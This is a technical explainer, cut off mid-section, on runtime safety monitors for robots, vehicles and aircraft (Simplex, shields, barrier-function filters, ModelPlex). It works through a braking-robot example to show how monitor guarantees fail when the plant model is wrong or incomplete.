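# Runtime safety monitors and the failures their models leave out, in robots, vehicles and power grids

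## Runtime monitors and the models they rely on

A runtime monitor observes a machine in operation and checks whether a safety condition holds or is about to fail. Many monitors can also intervene. In a runtime assurance system, the monitor can replace or alter the commands of a controller that nobody has fully verified, for example to brake a car, pull an aircraft away from the ground, or disconnect customers from a power grid whose frequency is falling. To intervene before damage occurs, the monitor must predict what will happen. It does this with a plant model, a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, so it cannot predict a danger that the model leaves out.

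The controller under supervision may be a human pilot, a neural network or ordinary software too complicated to prove correct. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the arrangement is attractive because the monitor's designers need to know nothing about how the controller works, so the safety check gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and a new version does not require a new proof. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the capability, but has authority over the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold. Safety then depends on the monitor, the plant model and the fallback, which is the action or controller that takes over when the monitor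 intervenes.

### One decision cycle

For example, a robot might drive straight towards a wall at 10 m/s. In its plant model, full braking decelerates the robot at 5 m/s², and the brakes take hold 0.2 s after the monitor triggers them.

At the start of each cycle, the sensors measure the robot's distance and speed, and the untrusted controller proposes a command, such as holding the present speed. The monitor feeds the measurements and the command into the plant model to predict the robot's state a moment later. It then checks whether the fallback, full braking, could still stop the robot from that state. If it could, the monitor passes the command through unchanged; otherwise, it discards the command and brakes. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new measurements.

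For this robot the check comes down to a distance. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the robot needs *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. That is 2 m of travel before the brakes take hold and 10 m of braking, so the monitor fires 12 m from the wall and the robot comes to rest just as it gets there. (A real design would add a margin.)

The safe set is the set of states from which the model predicts that the robot can be kept safe indefinitely. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but cannot avoid crashing. Designers can compute the safe set in advance, but the calculation becomes intractable for machines with many variables. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback in every cycle, which handles changing surroundings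 better but depends on forecasts that become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

A monitor's model also includes the time between its checks. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center derived a switching distance for a drone that follows another drone. They used the limits on both drones' speeds, the follower's maximum braking and the interval between the monitor's checks. While working on the proof, they discovered that they could prove the design safe only if they added an upper limit on that interval.

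### Simplex, shields and safety filters

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s and was first meant to make software upgrades less risky. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty replacement could halt production. Under Simplex, a new controller could run the live process while a trusted, simpler one stood ready to take over. In one demonstration, audience members planted bugs in the software that balanced an inverted pendulum. Changes to the software could improve the pendulum's control but not worsen it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to a process in semiconductor manufacturing. The defining feature of Simplex is the switch from one controller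 to the other. Our robot's own controller has full command until the 12 m mark, where control switches to the brakes.

Shields came later, from research on verifying hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) described how to generate a small circuit automatically from a few critical rules. The circuit changes a design's output only when that output would break a rule, and then as little as possible. Their example is a traffic-light controller that must never show green to two crossing roads. That shield needs no model of traffic because its rules involve only the lights and a signal that an emergency vehicle is coming, but a shield for a moving machine does need a model of its environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to software that learns by trial and error, computing the shield from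 a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. The calculation treats the environment as an opponent in a game and removes every action after which the opponent could force a violation. A car heading for a cliff therefore has to slow down long before the edge. The simplified model has to be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real environment can do.

A safety filter changes a proposed command only as much as needed to keep the modelled system in its safe set. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any supervisor that adjusts planned actions to prevent catastrophic failures. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is non-negative on safe states and may shrink only at a limited rate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) cites a 2014 paper that applied such a filter to adaptive cruise control. For the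 robot at distance *d* from the wall and speed *v*, ignoring the reaction time, a suitable function is *h* = 10*d* − *v*², where the 10 is twice the modelled deceleration. Suppose that *h* may fall each second at a rate no greater than its current value. At 20 m from the wall, a robot moving at 10 m/s may then hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder at 15 m, and at the full 5 m/s² at 10 m.

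Researchers partly disagree about which design behaves better in practice. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter, a rapid alternation between commands, with switching designs, and recommend filters as smoother, though they require more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the problems of barrier-function filters and favors Simplex where computing power is limited. Zheng and colleagues propose combining the methods, altering single actions for local violations and switching controllers for more serious problems. The choice matters less for the robot than it might seem, because the same figure of 5 m/s² sets the Simplex switching distance, determines which actions a shield permits, and appears in the filter's barrier function.

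### The same robot on a wet floor

Now suppose the floor is wet and the tyres can deliver only 2.5 m/s² of braking. The monitor fires at 12 m, as designed. The robot covers 2 m before the brakes take hold, leaving 10 m. Over those 10 m the square of its speed falls from 100 to 100 − 2 × 2.5 × 10 = 50, so it hits the wall at about 7.1 m/s.

Every component worked as specified. The sensor reported the right distance, the monitor triggered at the right moment according to its model, and the brakes came on fully and on time. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from that model. In this case, a difference in a single number was enough to invalidate the guarantee.

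A more cautious designer could have put 2.5 m/s² into the model from the start. The monitor would then fire at 22 m, and on a dry floor the robot would stop 10 m short of every wall it approached. Operators may switch off a monitor that intervenes needlessly too often.

### Five ways reality can leave the model

In the wet floor example, the model has the wrong braking parameter. This is a form of model mismatch, which means any difference between the plant model and the real system. A wrong parameter is the easiest form to prepare for, because a designer who knows that the value may vary can allow for a range.

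No range of parameter values can represent a variable or interaction that the model leaves out. Suppose that full braking draws so much current that the supply voltage drops and the brake computer restarts. The robot's model describes distance, speed and deceleration but not voltage, so this is an unmodelled failure mode, one that involves something absent from the plant model. A model can also leave out interactions between a machine's own parts. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues studied a ground rover that returns to its last charging station when the battery runs low. The mission planner's fallback saves the rover only if the navigation software switches to its own fallback at the same time, because the normal navigation controller is not guaranteed to stay within the energy budget. Separate, uncoordinated monitors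 on each component would not protect the rover from running out of charge.

A monitor can also fail when its model is right but its measurements are wrong. For example, the robot's laser may pass through a glass wall and measure the distance to a brick wall 5 m behind it, producing a false state estimate. The monitor then fires 12 m from the brick, which is 7 m from the glass. The robot travels 2 m, brakes for 5 m as the model predicts, and breaks the glass at 7.1 m/s, the same speed as in the wet-floor crash. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), barrier-function filters protect against an arbitrary controller when the full state is known and the model is correct. Zheng and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for symbolic representations of a scene. If the perception software leaves out a pedestrian, later reasoning can be formally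 correct but based on a false description of the scene.

The fourth source of error is other people and machines, which may behave in ways that the model assumes they won't. The robot's monitor assumes that obstacles stand still. If the obstacle is a forklift truck approaching at 2 m/s, it covers 4.4 m during the 2.2 s that the robot needs to stop, and 12 m is no longer enough. Designers can assume the worst instead. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, includes a demonstration in which the shield's model treats a second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision. This covers both hostile and careless flying, but only the moves that the model includes for the other drone. It would not cover a faster aircraft or a third one.

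Finally, the fallback may not have the effect the model assumes. The robot brakes and stops short of the wall, but a following truck hits it because it has stopped in a traffic lane. In the robot's model, standing still was safe. That assumption is reasonable for many ground vehicles, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air and needs another fallback, such as a circling path clear of obstacles. Slagel and colleagues state that Simplex depends on the monitor detecting trouble early enough for the fallback to correct it, and on the fallback being trustworthy.

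These categories partly overlap, and how an accident is classified depends on what the designers wrote into the model. If the robot's model had contained no braking limit, the wet floor would have exposed a missing variable. One accident can also involve several departures.

### Four questions for every accident

A report that a monitor "failed" could describe any of these cases. Four questions separate them.

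1. *Did the monitor fire?* On the wet floor it fired on schedule. At the glass wall it fired too late, and with no brick wall behind the glass it might never have fired. Silence can also be deliberate. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies F-16 fighters away from the ground, holds back its recovery manoeuvre during aerial refuelling and when a subsystem on which it depends has failed, as Hobbs and colleagues explain.

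2. *Which assumption failed?* The impact alone will not show it. The wet floor and the glass wall produced the same 7.1 m/s, yet a better estimate of friction would have done nothing about the glass, and a better sensor for glass would have left the braking distance as it was.

3. *Did the intervention help, do nothing or do harm?* The comparison is with what would have happened without it. On the wet floor the robot would otherwise have struck the wall at 10 m/s, so the braking halved the energy of the impact even though it did not prevent the crash. Harm is possible as well. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS could in principle roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, and its designers added integrity checks against failures of this kind. They also ranked their requirements in an order that can look backwards for a safety system: do no harm, do not interfere, and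 only then prevent collisions.

4. *Could a check of the assumptions have warned in time?* "In time" is the demanding part. Once the robot brakes, its own deceleration reveals the wet floor, but by then it has 10 m left and needs 20. A useful warning had to arrive at least 22 m from the wall, perhaps from wheels that slipped earlier in the run. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) considers a car that passes from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch, where a mismatch between predicted and measured wheel motion might prompt a fallback. The paper labels this sequence a hypothesis, and it would have the safety case show that detection comes early enough, that the fallback can keep the car safe, and that shared sensors do not undermine both. The glass wall is less forgiving. A check that used only the same laser would find measurements and model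 in full agreement until the moment of impact, so a warning would have to come from a different kind of sensor, such as ultrasound, or from a map that shows the glass.

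## What the safety proofs guarantee when the model is wrong

A safety proof for a runtime monitor shows that the machine stays in its safe set if the machine and its surroundings behave as the plant model describes. On the wet floor they did not, so the crash did not contradict the proof. How much protection remains when the model is wrong depends on the design and on the kind of error, and control theorists have partly worked out how.

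### The recoverable region in Simplex

A Simplex proof is about the trusted controller. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines the recoverable region as the set of states from which the trusted controller can satisfy the safety specification. The trusted controller therefore takes over as soon as the untrusted controller could take the machine out of this region before the next check.

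To find such a region, designers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls steadily while the trusted controller is in command. If this quantity starts below some level, it stays below, so the states below that level (a level set) form a region that the machine cannot leave under that controller. Hobbs and colleagues work through an example equivalent to a thruster pushing a mass along a line. The position *x* and velocity *v* must stay between −1 and 1. The trusted controller applies an acceleration of −*x* − *v*, which pulls the mass back to the centre and damps its motion. Under this controller, the function *V* = 1.2*x*² + 0.2*xv* + 1.1*v*² falls at the rate 0.2*x*² + 2*v*², which is positive everywhere except at rest in the centre. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square. The untrusted controller may issue any command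 inside the ellipse, provided that the monitor switches to the trusted controller just before *V* reaches 1.

The proof holds under some model error, although it was not designed to. If the thruster delivers only a fifth of the modelled damping, *V* still falls everywhere and the mass still cannot leave the ellipse once inside. At a twentieth, *V* rises in some states and the proof no longer holds, although the mass may well stay in the square for a while or permanently.

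Maderbacher and colleagues criticize many papers on Simplex for assuming a verified trusted controller and a correct switching rule. They call these assumptions very strong and note that the safety guarantees are lost without the verification step. Their own method computes the recoverable region by enclosing every trajectory that the model allows. The enclosures overestimate the range of possible trajectories and the errors accumulate, so the computed region is too small and the monitor switches to the trusted controller needlessly. To reduce these switches, the software tries to enlarge the region during operation, by proving that a state outside it is also recoverable when the untrusted controller heads there. The monitor then intervenes less often, but the new proofs use the same plant model as the old ones.

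A theorem prover can check this kind of argument step by step by computer. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, used one to reduce the safety of any Simplex design to three obligations. The machine must start in a safe state that either the switching condition or the fallback covers. The untrusted controller must stay safe between checks and hand over only in states that the fallback can handle. From any such state, the fallback must keep the machine safe for as long as it runs.

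Their example is a vehicle that starts at rest some distance from a wall. They assume nothing about its controller except a limit on acceleration. With 20 m of room, 5 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, and no delay in the brakes, a continuously checked vehicle could accelerate for 10 m, reach 10 m/s and brake over the remaining 10 m. If the checks are 0.2 s apart, the switching point has to move back to 8.1 m, because a vehicle that passes a check just before that point can be at 10 m by the next one. A theorem prover is very good at catching a failure to allow for the time between checks. But the proof assumes that the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s², so on a wet floor the third obligation still holds for the equations but not for the vehicle.

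### Checking the fallback at run time

There is no direct method for building a provably safe fallback for machines with nonlinear dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) therefore moves the check from design time to run time, so neither of its two controllers needs to be verified beforehand. At each step the untrusted controller proposes a command, and a second controller extends it into a plan, which is a finite list of commands whose last entry can repeat forever. A car's plan might be to steer to the roadside and stay there.

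The decision module then tests the plan on the plant model. If the plan is safe under every disturbance the model allows, the module stores it and executes its first command. If the plan fails, or the calculation takes too long, the machine continues with the plan stored earlier. In one case study, neural networks caused a collision when they flew simulated F-16s directly. Under this supervision, they could steer 15 aircraft across a circle while keeping them at least 1,500 feet apart.

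The proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and after each step it has either a new safe plan or the remainder of the old one. The remainder is still safe only if the step took the machine to a state that the model predicted. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation needs an accurate model, but they do not find this overly burdensome, since conventional control theory needs one as well.

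The comparison is fair, but this design could be more exposed to model errors than ordinary Simplex in one respect. A conventional fallback measures the state and corrects its commands as it goes. A stored plan is a fixed list of commands, and the design does not require the module to recheck it against the machine's actual state. If a gust stronger than any in the model pushes a drone off course while the module is rejecting new plans, the drone flies the old commands from the wrong position.

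### The game behind a shield

A shield's guarantee comes from a game between the machine and its environment, which the machine loses if it ever reaches a forbidden state. The winning region is the set of states from which the machine can avoid losing, whatever the environment does within the limits of the simplified model. The shield permits exactly the actions certain to keep the machine in that region.

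Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield does not let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow can raise the level by 6 litres, which could fill the tank completely from 94.

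If the mains pressure rises and 3 litres a second flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres takes the level to 102 and the tank overflows. A designer who expected pressure changes could have widened the range. A valve that jams open is harder to deal with. In the model, the valve closes on command and no water flows through it when it is closed. Adding a jammed valve to the environment's moves would empty the winning region, because the machine has no other way to stop the water. That result would still be useful at the design stage, since it means the tank needs a second valve or a drain.

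Under the construction's rules, the machine wins the game if the environment departs from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues justify this on the ground that the shield only has to work where the model is right, and they prove that a violation can occur only after the environment has broken the model. But once an observation contradicts the model, the machine can no longer lose, so every action counts as safe and a shield built exactly this way blocks nothing from then on. A designer could instead use the contradiction to trigger a fallback, as in ModelPlex, a method for generating monitors that compare a machine with its model during operation.

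### Barrier functions and bounded errors

A filter based on a control barrier function *h* permits only commands for which d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, where α is a positive constant (1 per second in the earlier robot example). At the boundary, where *h* = 0, it permits no command that would decrease *h*. So if *h* starts positive, it is guaranteed never to become negative, provided each command has exactly the effect the model predicts.

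A modest error can void this guarantee entirely. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) considers the equation d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *x*²*u*, where *x* must not exceed 2. A controller that does nothing (*u* = 0) is provably safe, because *x* shrinks towards zero by itself. But if a disturbance starts adding 1 to the control when *x* = 2, solving the equation shows that *x* becomes infinite after about 0.69 seconds. With the controller *u* = −*x*², which pushes back harder as *x* grows, the paper's theorem guarantees that *x* stays at or below 2.25 under the same disturbance.

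Kolathaya and Ames call this weaker guarantee input-to-state safety. The machine may leave the safe set, but it stays in a slightly larger set whose size depends on the disturbance. The theory lets engineers calculate the safety buffers they had long set by rule of thumb.

If the mismatch lowers d*h*/d*t* by at most a fixed amount δ, the filter guarantees only that d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h* − δ. When *h* is negative, −α*h* is positive, so the filter commands a return to the safe set, and the commanded return is faster the further out the machine is. At *h* = −δ/α, this return offsets an error of δ, so *h* can fall no further.

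Suppose, for example, that a cart must stay behind a line, with *h* as its distance from the line in metres and α = 2 per second. If a sloping floor makes the cart roll forward up to 0.4 m/s faster than commanded, it can cross the line by at most 0.2 m. The designer can allow for this by drawing the line 0.2 m further back. Doubling α would also halve the overshoot, but it would let the cart approach the line twice as fast and require sharper corrections. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) refines the trade-off by varying the strength of the correction with *h*, so the designer can choose how quickly safety degrades as the disturbance grows.

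The limit of −δ/α holds only if the system has some control in reserve, because outside the safe set the filter has to command more than it would at the boundary. The robot from the braking example has none. Its function *h* = 10*d* − *v*² reaches zero when only full braking can still prevent a collision. Below zero, the inequality requires more than 5 m/s², which the brakes cannot supply even on a dry floor. If the robot starts full braking at *h* = 0 on the wet floor, *h* keeps falling until the robot hits the wall, at *h* = −50.

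The guarantee also depends on knowing δ. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) warns that unmodelled dynamics can cause violations under a standard barrier function, and then adds a bounded disturbance term to the control command. Whether such a term can account for missing dynamics depends on how the bound is obtained.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, have a reasonable basis for their disturbance bound δ. Their filter uses a simple model of joint motion, leaves forces, contacts and balance to another controller, and treats the difference between the simple model and the full robot as the disturbance. Because they also have the full equations of motion, they know what the simple model omits and can tune the filter conservatively. A margin can therefore cover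 missing structure when engineers know about the omission and can bound its effect. They cannot derive δ for an omission that nobody has noticed.

### What a braking margin covers

For the braking robot, the natural margin is a minimum braking rate. Suppose the designer assumes at least 3 m/s². The robot then needs 2 m before the brakes take hold and 100/(2 × 3) = 16.7 m to stop, so the monitor fires 18.7 m from the wall. This is safe on any floor that meets the assumption. On a floor that provides 2.5 m/s², the square of the speed falls from 100 to 16.7 over the available distance, and the robot hits the wall at about 4.1 m/s.

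| Braking rate assumed in the design | Monitor fires at | Impact speed if the floor gives 2.5 m/s² | Unused distance if the floor gives 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 12.0 m | 7.1 m/s | 0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 14.5 m | 6.1 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 3 m/s² | 18.7 m | 4.1 m/s | 6.7 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 22.0 m | no impact | 10.0 m |

In general, the impact speed is the original speed multiplied by √(1 − *a*/*a*ₘ), where *a* is the real braking rate and *a*ₘ the assumed minimum. Because of the square root, the first small shortfall matters a good deal. A floor that gives 1% less braking than the assumed minimum leads to an impact at 1 m/s, and a 10% shortfall to one at 3.2 m/s. (The energy of the impact rises only in proportion to the shortfall, which is some comfort.)

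A more ambitious approach is to estimate the model's error during operation. Ordinary Simplex may stop working when physical damage changes the machine's dynamics, because its safety envelope is calculated for the undamaged machine. To address this, *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an estimator of the difference between real and modelled dynamics. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a robust fallback takes over, even if the machine is still well inside its envelope. The paper's example is a cart that balances a pendulum and has a damaged wheel, which increases friction.

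The proof assumes that the designer knows limits on the size of the unknown effect and on how fast it varies with the state. It also assumes that there is a minimum time between failures and that sensors and actuators never fail. A dragging wheel can satisfy these conditions, but a motor that loses power or a position sensor that sticks violates them.

### Why a range cannot stand in for a missing part

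Most of these margins widen a number that the model already contains. Some shields, for example, block an action when the chance of a violation is too high. A designer who is unsure of the model's probabilities can give each one a range and plan for the worst value in it. If the modelled chance of a robot's wheels locking when it brakes is 1%, and the designer allows for up to 5%, the shield's calculation remains valid on a floor where the chance is 4%.

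Suppose also that the brake computer restarts in one braking out of fifty, and that the model has no transition from "braking" to "brakes off". Leaving out a transition is the same as giving it a probability of zero. The ranges for the other probabilities don't change that zero, so the calculated risk is the same whether or not the computer restarts. A range of 0 to 2% for the restart would solve the problem, but the designer would have to think of the restart to include it.

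Missing structure can also make the trusted controller unsafe. In the example of the mass on a line, the modelled thruster responds at once. Suppose the real one builds up its force gradually, with a time constant of *T* seconds. The system now has a third variable, the actual force, which does not appear in *V*. A standard stability test shows that the mass still settles if *T* is below 1 second. If *T* is longer, the trusted controller makes the mass swing with growing amplitude, even from a tiny displacement inside the supposedly safe ellipse. In the original model, this controller is stable at any thruster strength, so testing a range of strengths in that model would not have revealed the problem.

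### The Rohrs counterexample

The classic case comes from adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. Adaptive controllers are not runtime monitors, but they are a good test of what a proof can cover because they are designed to cope with unknown parameters. By around 1980, theorists had proved several of these algorithms stable even when the designer didn't know the parameter values of the plant, the system being controlled. The proofs still required the designer to have the plant's structure right, for example that it was a first-order system, whose response to a steady input is a simple exponential.

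Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when the plant has fast dynamics that the model omits, or when an unmeasured disturbance affects its output. They found two operators with infinite gain in the error equations, meaning that there is no fixed limit on how much these operators can amplify a signal. As a result, sinusoidal commands at certain frequencies, or output disturbances, could drive up the controller's gain until the system became unstable.

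In their best-known example, the model is the first-order system 2/(*s* + 1), in the notation engineers use for the response of linear systems. The real plant has an additional factor, 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229), which dies away in a fraction of a second and hardly affects slow signals. The model is stable under any amount of negative feedback, but the real plant becomes unstable under proportional feedback at a gain of about 17.

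The adaptive algorithm has no such limit on the gain because the model doesn't require one. At about 16 radians per second, the fast dynamics delay the response so much that feedback reinforces an error instead of reducing it. A sinusoidal command at that frequency sustains the error, so the algorithm keeps raising the gain until it exceeds the real system's limit.

Changing the parameters of the first-order model does not help, because a stable first-order plant of this kind has no upper limit on gain, whatever their values. The proofs were correct, and the algorithms could handle the parameter errors they were designed for. The algorithms failed because the model left out something that would hardly show in a slow test.

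The result was controversial. The 1985 journal version came with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström and an editor's note that adaptive control researchers had discussed the paper extensively for years. Later work recovered guarantees by adding conditions. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose state the controller can measure, using an algorithm that keeps the adaptive parameter within bounds. This is progress for flight control, their intended application. The theorem does not cover nonlinear plants or plants with hidden states.

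### When the monitor cannot see the whole state

Most of the guarantees above also assume that the monitor knows the machine's state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves a limit on what any monitor can do without that knowledge. Consider two situations and an action that is safe in the first but unsafe in the second. Three numbers matter:

- the probability that the monitor refuses the action in the first situation, where it is safe
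- the probability that the monitor approves something unsafe in the second
- the statistical distance between the data that the monitor receives in the two situations, from 0 for identical data to 1 for data that always tell them apart

The monitor's false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the distance between the data from the safe and unsafe situations add up to at least 1. For the robot's laser, an open corridor and a corridor with a glass wall produce the same data, so the distance is 0. A monitor that lets the robot continue in 99% of open corridors must therefore let it drive into the glass at least 99% of the time. If an ultrasound sensor raises the distance to 0.9, that minimum drops to 9%. To keep both error rates to 1%, the robot needs sensors that raise the distance to at least 0.98. Better software cannot lower these limits, because the proof depends only on the data that reach the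 monitor.

The paper describes three ways to operate safely despite the ambiguity. The designer can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by keeping the robot out of buildings with glass walls. The monitor can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop before any possible glass. If no action is safe in both, the monitor can hand over to the fallback. All three methods require someone to have identified glass as a possibility beforehand.

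The wet floor fits the same scheme if friction is treated as part of the state, because wet and dry floors may produce almost the same data until the robot brakes or its wheels slip.

Uncertain measurements cause a further problem when a controller can try again after a refusal. Suppose a monitor tests each proposal separately and approves 5% of unsafe ones. If the errors are independent, a controller that submits ten unsafe proposals has a 40% chance of getting at least one through, and with fifty the chance is 92%. This can happen without malice, since learned planners commonly generate many candidates and use the first that passes.

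The paper addresses this by calculating the whole set of permitted actions from the sensor data and limiting the probability that the set contains any unsafe action, so the number of attempts makes no difference. The bound on total risk includes the chance that the true state lies outside the estimated range, plus a residual risk from the design-time safety argument. The paper takes that residual risk and the safe actions in each state as given, but in practice both have to come from a plant model.

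### Where the condition has to come from

Conditional guarantees are useful. If the proof is sound and the implementation is faithful to the design, no command from the untrusted controller can cause a violation while the assumptions hold. No amount of testing could establish this for a neural network. Test engineers can also use the assumptions to decide what to measure. After an accident, if the software matched the design and the proof was sound, at least one assumption must have been false, so investigators can check each one.

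The assumptions have to be tested empirically. For the robot with the 3 m/s² margin, that means measuring the braking rate on the worst floor, timing the brakes and trying the laser on glass. The proof doesn't give the probability that the results will stay within the assumed limits next winter or on another site. If a voltage drop restarts the brake computer, the investigators may not find that cause on their list, because the list came from a model that doesn't include voltage.

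## Monitors that check the model during operation

A safety proof depends on assumptions about the machine, and some monitors test those assumptions while the machine runs. Such a monitor compares the plant model's predictions with later measurements. If they differ too much, the proof may no longer apply, and the monitor triggers the fallback even though nothing dangerous has happened yet. The monitor doesn't need to identify the cause, since a wet floor and a restarting brake computer, for example, both make the robot slow down less than the model predicts.

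### ModelPlex: a runtime check derived from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer, in *ModelPlex*, derive the check from a verified hybrid model, which combines the controller's discrete decisions with differential equations for the physical motion. A theorem prover first shows that every run of the model is safe. The check is then whether any run of the model could lead from one measured state to the next. A monitor could not solve differential equations many times a second, so the prover attempts a proof in advance, using symbols in place of the measurements. It cannot complete the proof without the actual numbers, and the steps left unproved are arithmetic conditions on the measurements, which serve as the monitor.

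The running example is a water tank. If the tank holds 90 of a possible 100 litres and the controller makes a decision at least every 2 seconds, the model allows an inflow of at most 5 litres a second. The monitor checks that the chosen flow is within this limit, that no more than 2 seconds have passed, and that the new level equals the old level plus flow times time. If the controller chose 4 litres a second and the tank holds 95 litres one second later instead of 94, no run of the model matches this measurement, so the fallback takes over. A monitor that checked only for overflow would not detect the discrepancy.

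ModelPlex also checks each command before it reaches the actuators, as Simplex does. A further check, the prediction monitor, tests whether the command would keep the machine in its safe set until the next cycle even if the physics differs from the model by a bounded amount. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. Without a bound, the monitor still detects deviations at each measurement, but the fallback can only limit the damage.

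A monitor based on an exact model would trigger the fallback at every small measurement error, so the designer adds ranges for sensor error, clock drift and variation in the pump. The extended tank model also lets water drain at any speed, because the proof is meant to show that the tank won't overflow. The monitor therefore ignores leaks, which is sensible if the tank holds water but might not be if it holds acid.

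### Noisy sensors and strict checks

A sensor with a known maximum error leaves a range of possible true values. The monitors in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) therefore check whether any true values within that range could explain the measurements. The paper's example is an aircraft that must avoid another flying at constant speed, which it measures with an error of up to 0.1 units.

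Comparing only neighbouring measurements would miss a gradual drift. Readings of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 differ by 0.15 each time, which sensor error alone could explain. But the first reading puts the true speed between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second narrows it to between 0.55 and 0.60. The third puts it at 0.70 or higher, so the speed cannot have been constant. One version of the monitor keeps these running bounds and so detects the drift. The proof assumes that the sensors never exceed their stated error, and the paper leaves broken sensors to separate software that combines several sensors.

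Engineers may also have to loosen the check to make it usable. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the simulated car differed so much from the verified model that a strict check would have disabled the safety method in most situations. The researchers relaxed the check to test only whether the car remained in the model's safe set. This kept the method running but lost the early warning, since a car can depart from its model long before it leaves the safe set. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) measures the tolerance by testing in simulation how closely the driving software Autoware follows a verified model.

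### Learning with several candidate models

Detecting a mismatch does not determine what the machine should do next. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) let a learning agent stop pursuing efficiency after a violation and try to learn how to return to conditions that the model describes. They acknowledge in their next paper that such methods offer no formal guarantee while the model's assumptions do not hold.

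*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces a single model with a list of candidates, each with its own safety proof. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every model on the list, and deletes a model when an observation contradicts it. As the list shrinks, the agent has more actions to choose from. It can also choose safe actions that help to tell the candidates apart.

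For the braking robot, the list might contain a model of a dry floor (5 m/s²) and one of a wet floor (2.5 m/s²). The robot must then be ready to brake 22 m from the wall. A brief brake test at 26 m takes about 0.3 s and 3 m, which still leaves room to stop on a wet floor. If the test shows that the floor is dry, the robot deletes the wet model and can continue until it is 12 m from the wall.

The safety theorem requires the list to contain an accurate model. A floor that is dry at 26 m and wet at 12 m matches neither candidate, and by the time the robot reaches the wet part, it has deleted the candidate that would have kept it safe. One variant restores the full list whenever the agent starts a new subtask, for example when a car leaves an intersection and approaches a pedestrian crossing. This would help if the robot started a new subtask at the puddle.

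In a cruise-control simulation, the method had 204 fewer crashes over 1,000 training episodes than the 2018 approach, and no safety violations. The unknown was a single factor that multiplied the car's acceleration and stayed constant during each episode, so the simulation tested a wrong parameter value. The method can also handle structural differences, such as an obstacle that moves in a circle instead of standing still, if a designer or earlier data supplied the alternative. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that nobody can fully specify an open environment such as public roads, and that conditions can change in ways the designers never considered. If observations contradict every candidate, the published algorithm permits any action, as a shield does when its model is contradicted. A practical system would need a fallback for that case.

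### Alignment monitoring: scoring a model's predictions

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a probabilistic model has predicted so far, because a single observation rarely refutes such a model. For example, if the model predicts that a robot's wheels will lock 1% of the times it brakes, one locked wheel doesn't show that the model is wrong.

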